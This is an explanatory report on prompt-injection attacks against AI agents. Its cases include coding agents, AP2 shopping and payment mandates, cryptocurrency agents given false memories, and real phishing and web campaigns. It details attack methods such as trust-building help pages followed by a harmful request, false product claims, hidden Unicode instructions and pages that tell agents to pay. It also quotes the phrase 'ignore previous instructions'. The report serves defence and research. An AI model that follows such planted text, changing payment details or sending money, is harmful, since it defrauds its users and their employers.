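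In the first test, with the older GPT-4o-mini, the agents accepted 50.9% of the links. Adding three different sets of defensive instructions, designed for other attacks, changed this rate to 47.2%, 82.7% and 83.6%, so two of them made the agents much easier to fool. The wording could matter more than the address. In one example, the agents always rejected a recommendation that called the site "secure" and always accepted the same recommendation without that word. The researchers guess that the word prompted the model to think about security. They ran each attack only ten times per setting, so the rates are rough, but swings this large are a good reason not to let a model decide whether to accept a link.

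### Logins tied to a site

A password manager uses ordinary software to compare a site's address with the one stored with each login, so text elsewhere in a link does not affect the match. 1Password's version for Anthropic's Claude fills in a login only on a page that matches the websites saved with it. The user approves each login, and 1Password fills it in while Claude is not reading the page, so the password never reaches the model. Browser Use, the agent in LoginTrap's first comparison, also lets developers restrict a secret to named sites. In one setup that Browser Use describes, the model receives only a placeholder, and the software enters the real value in the form.

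In LoginTrap's notation, this takes the password out of B. The agent might click the false login button just as often, so the 93% might not change. But the manager would find no saved login for the attacker's address, so the agent would have no password to type. The attacker would then fail to steal a saved password even if the model treated everything in the pop-up as true. This is an inference from how the products work, since none of the three kinds of defence that Guo and colleagues list ties passwords to sites.

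The password manager protects only the information stored in it. If the user types a password into the request, or the agent knows the user's phone number and home address, the agent can still enter them on the fake page. LoginTrap counted an attack as successful if the agent entered any sensitive details, so a password manager might reduce its measured success rate much less than the rate of password theft.

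Site matching also has gaps. According to 1Password, its extension can suggest a login saved for one part of a site on other parts of the same domain, so an attacker who takes over one of those parts may be able to collect the login. Site matching also doesn't help once the user is logged in. In the Comet audit, planted text made the agent read the user's open Gmail account. The password manager also has to be out of the agent's reach, because Zenity Labs used Comet to take over a 1Password account. In the Claude version, 1Password removes its buttons and menus from the page while the agent is in control.

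Refusing to fill in a password also leaves the user's task unfinished. Ahmed and colleagues tested agents with phishing emails about real bills and account problems. The agent could find the genuine site's address in its records or in an older email. The most successful model, GPT-5-mini, safely logged in to the genuine site in 27.7% of cases. Opus 4.8 leaked nothing but never reached the genuine site. A user left with an unpaid bill may be tempted to follow the phishing link and type in the password themselves.

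### Five helpful pages, then a harmful request

Tying logins to sites offers little protection when an agent is already working inside its employer's systems and an outside page persuades it to misuse them. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of attack in November in *The Long Con on the Web*, using coding agents, which are built to write and run software but can also do office work such as handling invoices. In their attack, a website first helps the agent with its task, then presents a harmful request.

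The researchers built 56 simulated company systems by combining eight kinds of work with seven kinds of harm. In each one, the agent received an ordinary task, searched for instructions and found a site. The first five pages gave correct help, all of which the agent could check on its own system. The sixth page presented a harmful action as the next required step, along with a reference to an official-sounding policy, a shortcut, a warning of what would go wrong otherwise and a deadline. The agent had no way to check these claims.

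In one case, the agent was processing a travel reimbursement. The site contained instructions to send an outside travel company a payment confirmation letter in the finance department's name before a 16:00 deadline. The letter was unnecessary because the company's own approval process would have paid the reimbursement the next day. In another case, the harmful step was to change the account that would receive a supplier payment, which is invoice fraud. Many of the other cases involved different harms, such as deleting files or switching off security alerts.

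The attack worked against OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 in 48 of the 56 systems (85.7%), against ZCode with GLM-5.3-Flash in 38 (67.9%) and against QwenCode with Qwen3.7-Plus in 34 (60.7%), an average of 71.4%. The researchers counted an attack as successful only when the harmful change took effect on the simulated server. None of the agents made the harmful change in a control test with six helpful pages and no harmful request. The agents could complete every task without making the harmful change.

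Each agent had up to two tries per system, and one success was enough. The success rate for a single try would be lower unless the attack either always or never worked on each system. If the tries were independent and all the systems equally vulnerable, a single try would succeed about 47% of the time (1 − √(1 − 0.714)). The actual single-try rate probably lies between 47% and 71%.

The breakdown by type of harm is less reliable because Xu and colleagues contradict themselves. They report that all three agents failed in every case that involved sending a false statement in the company's name (24 out of 24), but in the same passage they describe ZCode as resisting almost all of these cases.

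### Did the agents learn to trust the site?

The researchers varied the number of helpful pages to find out whether the early help mattered. With no helpful pages, the final request succeeded in 25.0% of the systems against Codex and 37.5% against ZCode. With five, it succeeded in 85.7% against Codex and 67.9% against ZCode. The help also made two older injection methods more effective. The success rate of one rose from 25.0% to 55.4% against ZCode, but only from 23.2% to 32.1% against Codex.

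Xu and colleagues call this behaviour trust-like and acknowledge that they cannot show that the agent trusts as a human does. The agent may have come to rely on that particular site, or it may have continued because it was further into the task and the request looked like one more step. The researchers could have separated these explanations by having one site give the help and an unfamiliar site make the final request, but they describe no such test.

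The wording of the last page mattered at least as much as the help. When the researchers kept all five helpful pages but removed the reference to an official policy, the success rate against Codex fell to 12.5%, lower than the 25.0% reached with the full wording and no help. The same change reduced the success rate against ZCode to 41.0%.

A newer model was also easier to deceive. The attack on ZCode succeeded in 25.0% of the systems with the older GLM-5.1 and in 67.9% with GLM-5.3-Flash. The researchers found that the older model made more checks of its own and rejected suspicious steps more often, while the newer one worked through the instructions more efficiently.

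### Could such a site reach a real company?

This attacker needs far more information than the one in LoginTrap. To write a convincing help page, they must know how the company does the task, what the agent will search for, and which optional feature of the company's software could cause harm. A former employee might know this, and much of it may be public for widely used software. Even so, the same page will not work against every company.

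For the attack to work, the agent also has to find the site. Xu and colleagues put harmless versions of their pages on the public web and had ZCode search for help through Bing. It found the right page in 46 of the 56 cases and used it in 43. In the ten failed searches, pages with similar titles ranked higher. All the products and companies were fictional, so the pages did not compete with official documentation. An attacker imitating a real product's help site would probably find it harder to rank well.

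The researchers' defence adds instructions that make the agent run three checks before any operation listed as sensitive. The action must come from a user request or a company rule, there must be no safe way to finish the task without it, and a table of permissions must allow it. With these instructions, the attack never succeeded against Codex or ZCode, and both agents completed every task. Four rival defences let some attacks through on at least one agent, but the researchers had rewritten them as instructions too, so the results do not apply to the original versions.

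The attack pages were the same as before, so the perfect score does not cover adaptive attacks. The model also applies the checks itself, and nothing else blocks the action if it gets one wrong. Ahmed and colleagues tested a similar rule, which told agents to enter personal data only on a service's official site. In the inbox test, the rule cut GPT-5.6 Luna's leaks from 43.8% to 12.5%. It also cut Gemini 3.6 Flash's leaks from 16.7% to 6.2%, but the share of genuine requests that Gemini did not complete rose from 31.2% to 87.5%.

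## Shopping and wallet agents: valid payments the user did not intend, 2025–2026

A payment system can stop a deceived agent from spending money on its own authority by refusing any order that lacks the user's signed approval. Google designed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced on 16 September 2025, to work this way. AP2 is a shared set of rules and message formats for shops, digital wallets and AI agents, and it stores each approval in a mandate, a digitally signed record of what the user has authorised. The signatures protect an order once it exists, but planted text can influence the agent earlier, while it is still choosing what to order.

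### Three mandates for one pair of shoes

Suppose a user asks a shopping agent for basketball shoes to wear outdoors. In version 0.1 of AP2, the agent writes its understanding of the request into an intent mandate, and the user confirms it. The agent sends the mandate to the shop's agent, which offers matching shoes. The chosen pair goes into a cart mandate, along with the exact price and delivery details. The shop signs the cart first, which commits it to selling those shoes at that price. The sample cart in the protocol's documentation contains one pair of Nike Air Max 90 at $120.

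The shopping agent then shows the user the cart and asks how they want to pay. It prepares a payment mandate, which links the $120 charge to that cart and can show the bank that an AI agent took part. The agent sends the user to a trusted screen on their own device, where they check and confirm the order. The device signs, and the wallet releases the payment details to the shop's payment processor.

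| Mandate | What it records | Who signs it | What the signature proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | The agent's understanding of the request | The user, if the agent will buy in their absence | The user approved that description |
| Cart | The items, price and delivery details | The shop, then the user | The shop agreed to the sale and the user approved it |
| Payment | The amount, the payment method and the agent's involvement | The user, through their device | The user authorised that charge for that order |

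A device makes a digital signature by combining a secret key with the exact contents of the record. Anyone with the matching public key can check the result, and changing the price from $120 to $150 would make the check fail. A valid signature therefore proves that someone with the right key approved this order and that nobody altered it afterwards, but not that the agent compared the shoes fairly with the alternatives.

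Before any cart exists, the agent reads product descriptions written by the shops. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, and it treats every model and agent as a potential attacker. The threats it lists include an agent choosing a malicious product. To limit the damage, the protocol uses constraints, such as a maximum price or a list of approved sellers, which ordinary software checks against the final order. A $150 limit would stop planted text from causing a $500 charge, but the text could still make the agent pick a bad pair of shoes for $149.

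### The planted shoe description

*Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta, January 2026) tested this weakness in a controlled experiment. The researchers built a shopping system that followed AP2's process for a user who is present, and ran its four agents on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each condition had ten trials, all using invented data and starting with the same request for outdoor basketball shoes.

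In the indirect attack, a shop hid an instruction in its product's description to rank that product first. The product came first in all ten trials. In ten trials without the instruction, no irrelevant product came first. Six of the manipulated rankings plainly contradicted the user's wishes, such as a preference for a brand. In the other four, the product partly matched the request, so the instruction's effect was less clear.

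The researchers also tested a direct attack, in which a malicious user typed requests for other customers' data. The system leaked another customer's data in two of ten trials and made partial attempts to retrieve it in three more. In one leak, it accepted the user's claim to be someone else without checking again. As with Tenable's travel-booking agent, this was partly a fault in the surrounding software, which could have refused to look up any account except the logged-in user's.

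Ten trials are too few to give precise rates. The 95% confidence interval is about 72% to 100% for the ranking attack and about 6% to 51% for the data leak. These intervals cover only the model's random variation on one request, so they don't show how the attack would work on other products or with other wording. By 2026, Google had also released several models newer than the one tested.

The main limit on the result is that the researchers counted an attack as successful when the product reached the top of the list, whether or not anyone bought it. The user still had to review the cart and approve the payment, and someone who had asked for a particular brand could notice the wrong one. A user with no strong preference would be less likely to notice a problem, because the cart doesn't show the better shoes the agent passed over.

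If that user pays and receives the shoes, the shop has won a sale dishonestly but has not stolen the payment. The loss would be greater if the shoes were fake or never arrived, but the experiment did not test either case.

### When the user is not there to check

Google's April 2026 update removed the final review for some purchases. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* lets a user set conditions, leave, and have the agent buy later. A checkout mandate replaces the cart mandate, and the checkout and payment mandates each have an open and a closed form. The user signs the open mandates, which contain constraints such as a price limit. When the agent finds something to buy, it uses its own key to sign closed mandates for that exact order. The shop and the wallet then check that the closed mandates fit the constraints.

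Little changes for a user who stays, since they still approve the exact order, but if the user leaves, the constraints have to replace that final review.

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, August 2026) showed how planted text could loosen those constraints before the user signed them. In its example, a user asks for one camera costing no more than $50. A separate agent in the shopping system compares each proposed mandate with the user's request, but a software update has changed that agent's instructions so that it accepts differences that seem justified.

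The seller's terms falsely state that a $50 camera may need up to $80 of "headroom". Its pricing tool also returns a range of $50 to $80 and leaves out who will receive the money. The shopping agent copies this into an open mandate with an $80 ceiling and no restriction on the seller, and the checking agent raises no objection. The user sees the higher ceiling, accepts the explanation and signs. The seller then charges $80 for the same camera, and every signature is valid.

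This demonstration required a faulty update, a dishonest seller and a user who approved the higher limit. Aviv and colleagues ran it on their own test system, because no complete public version of AP2 existed, and they give no success rate. They propose that the trusted screen show the exact maximum and reject any amount above the user's limit. Ordinary software can make that check, here comparing $80 with $50, without processing the seller's explanation.

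The camera attack was one of five demonstrations. The other four exploited weaknesses that a better model would not fix, such as look-alike tool names and poor separation between customers' data. The researchers listed 48 threats and rated eight as high-risk in at least one type of system.

For example, they rated the attack that plants text before the signature at 7.2 out of 10, just above the high-risk threshold of 7.0. They averaged a conventional severity score of 8.3 with a score of 6.5 for risks specific to agents, then multiplied by 0.97 because the attack had been demonstrated but not seen in use. They assumed that no defences were in place, and the scores are not estimates of how often attacks would succeed.

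### A false claim that a product is discontinued

In September, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) reported larger tests in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*. They ran three attacks on Google's sample software for version 0.2, in the mode where the user is present. In each attack, a dishonest shop controlled only the text about its products.

Two of the attacks used commands, which the researchers tested on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the sample software's default model. One made the agent look up another customer's payment methods in 90% of 50 trials, revealing a short description of a card but not its full number. The other changed the signed cart in 56% of 50 trials, for example by adding an item or raising a price. The first versions of the planted text had worked in only 32% and 14% of trials, and the researchers rewrote it twice, so the final rates apply to an attacker who can practise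 on the same model.

The third attack used false product information instead of a command. For example, the shop falsely stated that the cheaper of two suitable products had been discontinued and that a more expensive one had replaced it. On Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the agent then recommended the more expensive product in 73.3% of 90 trials. The claim looks like ordinary business information, as do the false bank details in a supplier's email.

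Newer models did not reliably resist the attack. It worked on all 17 Google models tested, with success rates from 23.3% to 73.3%. The rate was 55.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model in the shoe experiment, and 48.1% for the newer Gemini 3.6 Flash. It was 41.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but only 1.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which often checked availability with the shop or suggested another option.

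Louck and colleagues also tried the false claim on Google's consumer assistant. When they pasted the most effective version into the chat, the assistant rejected it in all eight trials. When the assistant read the same sentence on a web page, it recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials, compared with none of 12 when the page lacked the sentence. Bing Chat showed a similar difference in 2023.

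### Tying the signature to the choice

The researchers' defence, A-VIP, checks whether the order matches what the user asked for and what the shop displayed. To protect payment details, it has the wallet identify the customer from the logged-in session instead of letting the agent specify whose account to look up, so a planted command can't substitute someone else's email address.

A-VIP protects the cart by saving a copy of the product listing when the agent displays it. Ordinary software then compares the signed cart with that copy. The items and prices must match, the quantity must not exceed the user's request, and the total must equal the sum of its parts. The payment must also go to the shop that displayed the product.

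These checks blocked both attacks that used commands, and they blocked no legitimate orders in the tests. Rewording the planted text does not bypass them, because they don't interpret it. But they accepted all 68 carts that the false claims produced, since each contained a real product at its displayed price.

For those cases, A-VIP asks the user before buying anything that costs more than the cheapest suitable product, unless the user has set a budget. It flagged all 68 carts, but it also interrupted 16 of 24 legitimate purchases in which the more expensive product was the right choice. The researchers chose those 24 cases to test this problem, so ordinary shoppers might see fewer unnecessary questions. The check works only if the user reads the question and rejects the purchase, which the experiment did not test.

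All 16 interruptions came from requests without a budget. Louck and colleagues conclude that stating a budget removes the unnecessary questions without weakening the protection. That seems too optimistic when the budget is generous. If suitable shoes cost $90 and the user allows $150, a false claim could steer the agent to a $140 pair without triggering a question. Some agents in the tests on rebuilt scam sites similarly misread spending limits.

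The price rule also misses a dishonest shop that offers the lowest price. A convincing fake shop could sell cheap shoes it never intends to deliver, and the order would pass every check. A-VIP adds about 20 milliseconds of processing to a typical purchase and needs no extra calls to a language model, so its main inconvenience is the interruptions.

Some of AP2's existing constraints also worked well when the software used them. In tests by Louck and colleagues, a list of approved sellers rejected all 634 orders in which planted text had redirected the payment. A price limit rejected all 534 orders with inflated prices, but accepted all 597 orders with an unwanted extra item because the total had not changed.

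Google's sample agent for absent users fills in these constraints, but the one for users who are present leaves them empty. A list of approved sellers also has to be enforced. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026) lists 14 flaws in the same version, including unenforced restrictions on who gets paid. Google accepted the report about leaked payment details as a moderate-severity bug, but the attack still worked on the current sample software when the September paper appeared.

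### A false memory in a cryptocurrency agent

Some cryptocurrency agents can send money from a wallet without asking anyone to sign the order. ElizaOS is open-source software for building agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. According to *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025), agents built with it managed more than $25 million. The researchers, from Princeton University and the Sentient Foundation, gave an ElizaOS agent a wallet and an X account.

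The researchers began with a simple attack, in which a reply on X asked the agent to transfer 0.001 ether, a cryptocurrency, to "my other account". The agent made the transfer, first on a test network, where the coins have no value, and then on the main Ethereum network with real money. The researchers staged the demonstration with their own accounts, but the request resembled payment instructions that others have found on live web pages. They stopped the attack by marking replies as untrusted data and instructing the model not to obey them.

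The attacker got past that defence by planting a false memory. They sent the agent a Discord message containing a made-up conversation in the format ElizaOS used for stored history. In it, the agent appeared to have already sent money to the attacker's address. The message ended with a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered only the question, but the software stored the whole message.

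ElizaOS kept one history for all its users and services. When another user later asked for a transfer on X, the software retrieved the false conversation and added it to the model's context. The agent then sent the money to the attacker's address. This part of the demonstration used only test coins.

The planted text changed only the destination of a transfer the user had requested, so removing unneeded tools would not have helped. Instructions to distrust outside material also failed, because the fake conversation looked like the agent's record of its earlier work.

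In a separate test, the researchers wrote a false instruction directly into an agent's memory database. The agent then sent the money to the attacker's address instead of the one in the user's request. Software outside the model could have caught this by comparing the two addresses before making the payment.

Patlan and colleagues also built a benchmark of more than 150 cryptocurrency tasks to compare false memories with ordinary planted commands. The commands almost never worked against Claude Sonnet 3.7, but false memories succeeded 55.1% of the time against the most advanced reasoning model the researchers tested. The researchers inserted the false memories themselves, so these rates don't account for the difficulty of getting them into a real agent's history.

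Further training helped much more than warnings. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 14B, a small open model, on examples that included attacks through memory. Across a test set of 121 attacks, the success rate fell from 85.1% to 1.7%, and the model still completed 87.1% of its tasks without an attack. But the test used only single-step tasks, so it does not show whether the protection would last through a longer series of trades.

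### Who bears the loss

AP2's signed records can help settle a dispute, but they do not determine who pays. Version 0.1 lists common disputes and the evidence for each. If the agent picks the wrong shoes and the user approves the cart, the evidence is a signed cart showing those shoes, which would tend to help the shop. If the agent buys something outside the limits that an absent user set, the evidence is the mismatch between the intent mandate and the order, which would help the user.

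The table is only a guide, and the protocol leaves liability to each payment network's contracts. Version 0.2 also does not cover how to resolve disputes. Neither version sets a rule for a shop that deceives the agent with planted text, and such a shop could present the user's signed approval in its defence. The mandates record the final order but not all the product descriptions the agent read, so the user would need a separate copy of the planted text.

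Banks may have even less information. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes a banking conference panel on how to verify what a shopper had delegated to an agent. A bank may see what the agent spent without seeing what the user authorised. AP2 can give the bank more of this information, but only with the user's consent and under the bank's or card network's rules.

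Existing consumer law also depends on what counts as authorisation. In the United States, the Truth in Lending Act limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit-card use to $50. It defines unauthorised use as a charge that gives the cardholder no benefit and is made by someone without actual, implied or apparent authority. A user who told an agent to buy shoes and received them might struggle to show that the charge was unauthorised, even if planted text influenced the choice. A user whose card details leaked to a stranger would have a much stronger case.

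Wagman (2026) argues in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that "authorization to spend is not authorization to judge". On that view, permission to buy shoes would not make the user responsible for every bad decision the agent made. But the agent cannot be held legally responsible under existing US law, as PYMNTS points out in *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), so the loss has to fall on a person or a company.

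A bank or card network can examine the evidence and reverse a card payment, but Patlan and colleagues warn that blockchain transfers are irreversible. Even if an ElizaOS user proved that a false memory had redirected a payment, they could get the money back only if the recipient returned it.

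## What criminals have been seen to try: payment pages and false invoices, 2025–2026

Researchers staged almost all the attacks described so far, mostly with invented companies or their own accounts. On 22 October 2026, the email security company Sublime Security saw a real attempt at fraud, a campaign of false invoices that carried an invisible instruction for any AI agent reading the recipient's mail. Trent describes the campaign in detail but does not report that any agent followed the instruction or that any company paid.

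### One email for the controller and the agent

The emails mostly went to financial controllers, who oversee a company's accounts, and contained bills for about $88,000 that appeared to come from a North American cybersecurity company. The sender posed as a co-founder or chief executive of the recipient's company and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire. A fake reply chain made the bill look like part of an existing conversation.

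Invoice fraud has worked this way for years without AI. The new part was a line, invisible to the controller, that instructed an agent to forward the email, with its PDF attachment unchanged, to an accounts-payable address at the same company.

The attackers seem to have researched their targets. The address used plus addressing, a feature of many mail systems that ignores anything between a plus sign and the @ sign when choosing a mailbox. The attackers put a variation of the controller's username after the plus sign. The part before the plus sign still had to match a working mailbox, and they may only have guessed that part.

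In the bookkeeper example, the criminal wanted the assistant to send private information out of the firm. Here the agent only had to move a false invoice one step closer to payment, so a ban on forwarding mail to outsiders would not have stopped the attack. The forwarded copy would have come from the controller's mailbox, so a clerk could easily have assumed that the controller had approved the bill. Trent points out that the copy might also have triggered automated invoice processing.

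The email gave the attackers two chances. The controller might believe the bill and pass it on for payment. If the controller ignored or never opened the email, an agent sorting the inbox might forward it anyway. Adding the hidden line took the attackers almost no effort, but it made the email easier to catch. Sublime's filter treated the invisible characters as a warning sign, along with the invented replies and the request for money from an unfamiliar sender.

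Sublime also tested the email on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some recognised the injection and recommended reporting the email. Trent doesn't name the models or say how many times Sublime tested each one.

Even the first result is hard to interpret. A model that didn't mention the hidden text may have ignored it, or the software may have removed the invisible characters first. A summary that repeated the instruction could have helped the controller by revealing a strange request that was not visible in the email. None of the three results shows whether an agent with a forwarding tool would have used it.

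Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (July 2025) had already reported malicious prompts aimed at AI assistants and hidden in harmless-looking emails. The October campaign is a more specific example because its hidden instruction served the same invoice fraud as the visible text.

### Phishing emails that try to fool the scanner

Scholten and Filar (2026) wrote in June, in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, that almost all the injections Sublime had previously seen tried to make AI security tools classify a malicious email as harmless. The intended victim of such an email is still a person. The planted text only helps the email reach the inbox, and the fraud then depends on the recipient clicking a link or paying a bill.

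An email sent on 6 September 2025 claimed to contain an invoice from the travel site Booking.com. According to SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners*, it also contained a large block of hidden text with instructions for a language model to classify the email as "benign". The email included irrelevant comments in several languages, probably to confuse scanners that check which language an email uses.

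Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* calls an injection "direct" if it tries to make an agent take an action and "indirect" if it tries to make security software misjudge an email. Both are indirect in the sense that Greshake and colleagues introduced, so Sublime's findings are easy to misread.

Sublime Security also uses "prompt injection" for text that contains no instructions. In a May 2026 post, it described a phishing email that included text copied from a newsletter. The newsletter had previously passed spam filters, and the attacker hoped that its text would make the phishing email look harmless too. Such text can mislead a classifier, but it doesn't tell a model to do anything. Scholten and Filar's "almost all" therefore seems to cover a broader group of attacks than what most researchers call prompt injection.

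Scholten and Filar's own example from June is also ambiguous. The email asked the recipient to review a document and led through several redirects to a fake login page. A small grey passage far below the visible message looked like information about the tabs open in Microsoft's Edge browser. It was written in the voice of an AI assistant and ended with a statement that the assistant ignored any embedded instructions. Scholten and Filar interpret this as an attempt to make a security scanner treat the passage as its own reasoning and overlook the phishing link.

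The attacker may also have included the passage by accident. It begins with a remark about avoiding certain formatting because old HTML editors skip it, which sounds like a request to a chatbot helping to write the email. The rest could be background text given to the chatbot, which the attacker copied along with the finished email. Scholten and Filar don't discuss this possibility, and the email alone isn't enough to confirm it or rule it out.

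A researcher found what looked like AI instructions in a 2025 phishing campaign against Gmail users. In TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection in Email Phishing*, the researcher says the text strongly suggested prompt injection but could also have been meaningless filler or a deliberate false clue.

### Invisible characters without a hidden message

Microsoft (2026) describes a much larger campaign that could easily have been mistaken for prompt injection. Its researchers were searching emails for Unicode tag characters, the invisible characters that the October invoice used. The first version of their search flagged harmless emails containing the flag emojis of England, Scotland or Wales, which also use tag characters. After they excluded these emojis, most of the remaining matches came from security software, mailbox providers and people testing the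 technique.

On 9 February 2026 the number of matching emails jumped from about 21,000 a day to more than 1.3 million. It later peaked at 2.37 million in a day and stayed high until mid-May. Counting every match as a prompt injection would have made prompt injections appear to increase sixtyfold overnight.

But when Microsoft examined a sample of the emails, it found no hidden instructions. They were ordinary phishing emails that offered business loans and credit. The senders had inserted a single invisible character into words such as "funding" so that filters would miss them.

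Tag characters can serve both purposes because most of them correspond to ordinary letters, digits and symbols. In the October invoice, Sublime decoded the characters into a readable instruction. In the loan emails, each was an invisible space in the middle of a word, so they formed no instruction. An analyst can tell the two uses apart by decoding the characters, but not by counting the emails that contain them.

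The trick probably helped the senders less than one might expect from its scale. Microsoft says over 99% of the emails triggered other defences, such as checks on the sender, the links and the visible text. The security company Fortra had also documented the broader campaign before the senders started using tag characters, and the campaign continued after they stopped.

Microsoft thinks the senders chose these characters because AI security research had made them well known. That is plausible, since spammers had long used other invisible characters to break up words, while this set had been largely forgotten. Microsoft recommends removing the characters before a spam filter or an AI assistant reads the email, which would counter both uses.

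### Web pages that tell agents to pay

Researchers have found more direct attempts to get money in instructions planted on web pages. In a March 2026 report, Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 identified 22 techniques for writing and hiding such instructions, based on pages found through its own monitoring. Four of the 12 examples it published were attempts to make an agent spend money.

One page instructed the agent to open a PayPal link and send $5,000. Another advertised running shoes for $45, and its hidden text claimed that the agent was being tested and would fail unless it bought the shoes immediately. The other two pushed agents to make a donation and to sign their user up for a paid subscription.

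Unauthorised transactions made up 6.2% of the attackers' aims in Unit 42's chart. The most common aim, at 28.6%, was to make a model produce irrelevant output, such as a recipe. Unit 42 doesn't say how many pages it analysed, so the 6.2% could represent a handful of pages or hundreds. It also rated each attack's severity by the content of its instructions, so an instruction to send $5,000 counts as high severity even if no agent ever read it.

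The scam advertisement for "military" glasses is stronger evidence of criminal intent. The page had a fake discount, invented customer comments and a button that led to a checkout on another site. In the planted text, the author claimed that a compliance team had already approved the advertisement. The author also numbered and named the hiding methods in notes in the page's code, which suggests working through a list of known techniques. Like the emails aimed at security scanners, the page had to get past an automated reviewer before it could be used to defraud people.

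Another page imitated a betting company and claimed, in visible text at the bottom, to be the company's only official site in India. Unit 42 classified this as an attempt to make AI search tools recommend a phishing site. Such a claim doesn't need to be hidden because it looks like ordinary marketing to a human visitor.

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten cases that Forcepoint, another security company, found by searching live sites for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". Two involved payments. One was a donation request in a page's metadata. The other was the $5,000 PayPal instruction, found on a site that was also in Unit 42's report, so the two companies' reports aren't independent evidence of two $5,000 scams.

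Several of the other cases look like jokes or puzzles. One page asked for a poem about corn, another told the model to keep inserting the word "cows", and a third labelled its instructions "AI funnies". A page that asked for a secret key also told the model not to reveal "the flag", which is what players look for in hacking contests. Sewani classifies these as attacks such as denial of service and credential theft, but the wording fits site owners amusing themselves just as well.

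It is hard to tell whether the PayPal instruction was a serious attempt at fraud. Sewani argues that the exact amount, link and steps show that its author intended an agent to carry it out immediately, but a joke could be just as specific. The PayPal account also had the same name as one of the two sites where Unit 42 found the instruction, which would be careless for a criminal trying to avoid being traced. Neither report identifies anyone who sent the money.

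### The $3 licence fee

A fraudulent payment is more convincing when it is small and appears to be part of the agent's job. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a site that posed as documentation for a Python library. Its operator filled the page with search terms so that an agent looking for help installing the library would be likely to find it.

According to the hidden text, a missing licence was causing an error, and the agent could fix it by buying a $3 developer key. The page repeated this claim in structured data, which describes a page's contents to search engines. Zscaler suggests that some agents may trust such data more than ordinary page text. The agent could pay by card or send about 0.0012 ether, and the page would then generate a fake key.

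This fee could get past controls that would stop the $5,000 transfer. A user may well allow an agent to make small purchases, and developers sometimes pay for access to software. The site also showed human visitors the same payment options, so, like the October invoice, it could defraud either a person or an agent.

Zscaler ran a controlled test of the page in an isolated environment, with no real money. It built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, set no spending limit, and ran it with 26 models. Four made the payment: Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

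These results show only what Zscaler's own agent did, although Zscaler describes them as "measurable real-world impact". A commercial agent might ask its user before paying. Zscaler also doesn't report how many times it ran each model, so the other 22 might sometimes pay too.

A second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text on the page instructed models to treat it as the official site and list it first in search results. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when Zscaler also gave them the genuine DeBank site. GPT-5.4 accepted it when given the fake and other pages but not the genuine site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given only the fake. Ahmed and colleagues similarly found that agents gave away fewer passwords when they had a list of official addresses.

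Zscaler linked the licence-fee site to ten code repositories on GitHub, each of which pointed to a similar site. One of these sites was the running-shoe site from Unit 42's report, so one operator may be behind both payment scams. The $5,000 page also appears in two reports, so adding up the three companies' lists overstates the number of separate attempts to make agents pay.

### How common planted text is

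In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the web contains planted instructions, which lists of striking examples can't show. They used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and searched 1.2 billion addresses from October 2025 for 3,963 phrases associated with prompt injection. They then checked the matches to remove tutorials, news articles and other harmless uses.

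Of 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real injections. They appeared on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million, across 285 hosts (roughly, separate websites). About 81% came from the sites' own operators rather than outsiders posting comments or listings.

Page counts can overstate how many people are planting instructions. One wording, which told the model to send its user to a particular site, appeared 1,262 times on 359 pages of a single host. The full collection had 15,387 cases, including 3,312 from two services that scan internet-connected computers, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of the total. Sewani takes reused wording as a sign of organised tools, but site owners can also copy from one another, and Khodayari and colleagues found no evidence of coordination.

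The largest group, with 8,894 injections, was meant to disrupt AI systems, usually by making them produce nonsense. Another 4,093 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted material, 3,096 to detect bots, and only 13 to steal data. Some injections belonged to more than one group. The researchers had no category for payment fraud, so their study doesn't show how many pages like the $3 licence site exist.

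In April 2026 Google published the results of a similar search of Common Crawl. Google searched for known phrases, used its Gemini model to classify the results, and then had people review them. It found pranks, advice for AI summaries, attempts to promote businesses, and text meant to keep AI systems away. The malicious examples it described were mostly crude attempts to steal data or delete files. Google thought many came from individual site owners who were experimenting or joking.

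Google also reported that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no totals, so the increase could have been from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Google lists no payment category, so the figure doesn't show whether payment fraud increased.

Both studies probably missed the more careful attacks. Searching for phrases like "ignore previous instructions" mostly finds text that uses such phrases, which partly explains why 99% of the injections Khodayari and colleagues found tried to replace the model's task outright. The October invoice simply gave the agent a task, written in characters that an ordinary phrase search wouldn't match. The archive also leaves out private email and most social media, and a criminal's site can show planted text to AI agents while sending the archive a clean page. Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a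 minimum for this reason.

The researchers tested 100 injections on 13 models to see whether the planted text worked. They gave each model the page in four formats and asked for a summary. The models followed the planted text in 81 of 5,200 trials, or about 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, when small models received the page as plain text. Converting a page to plain text removes the code that shows which parts were hidden, so a planted instruction looks like any other sentence.

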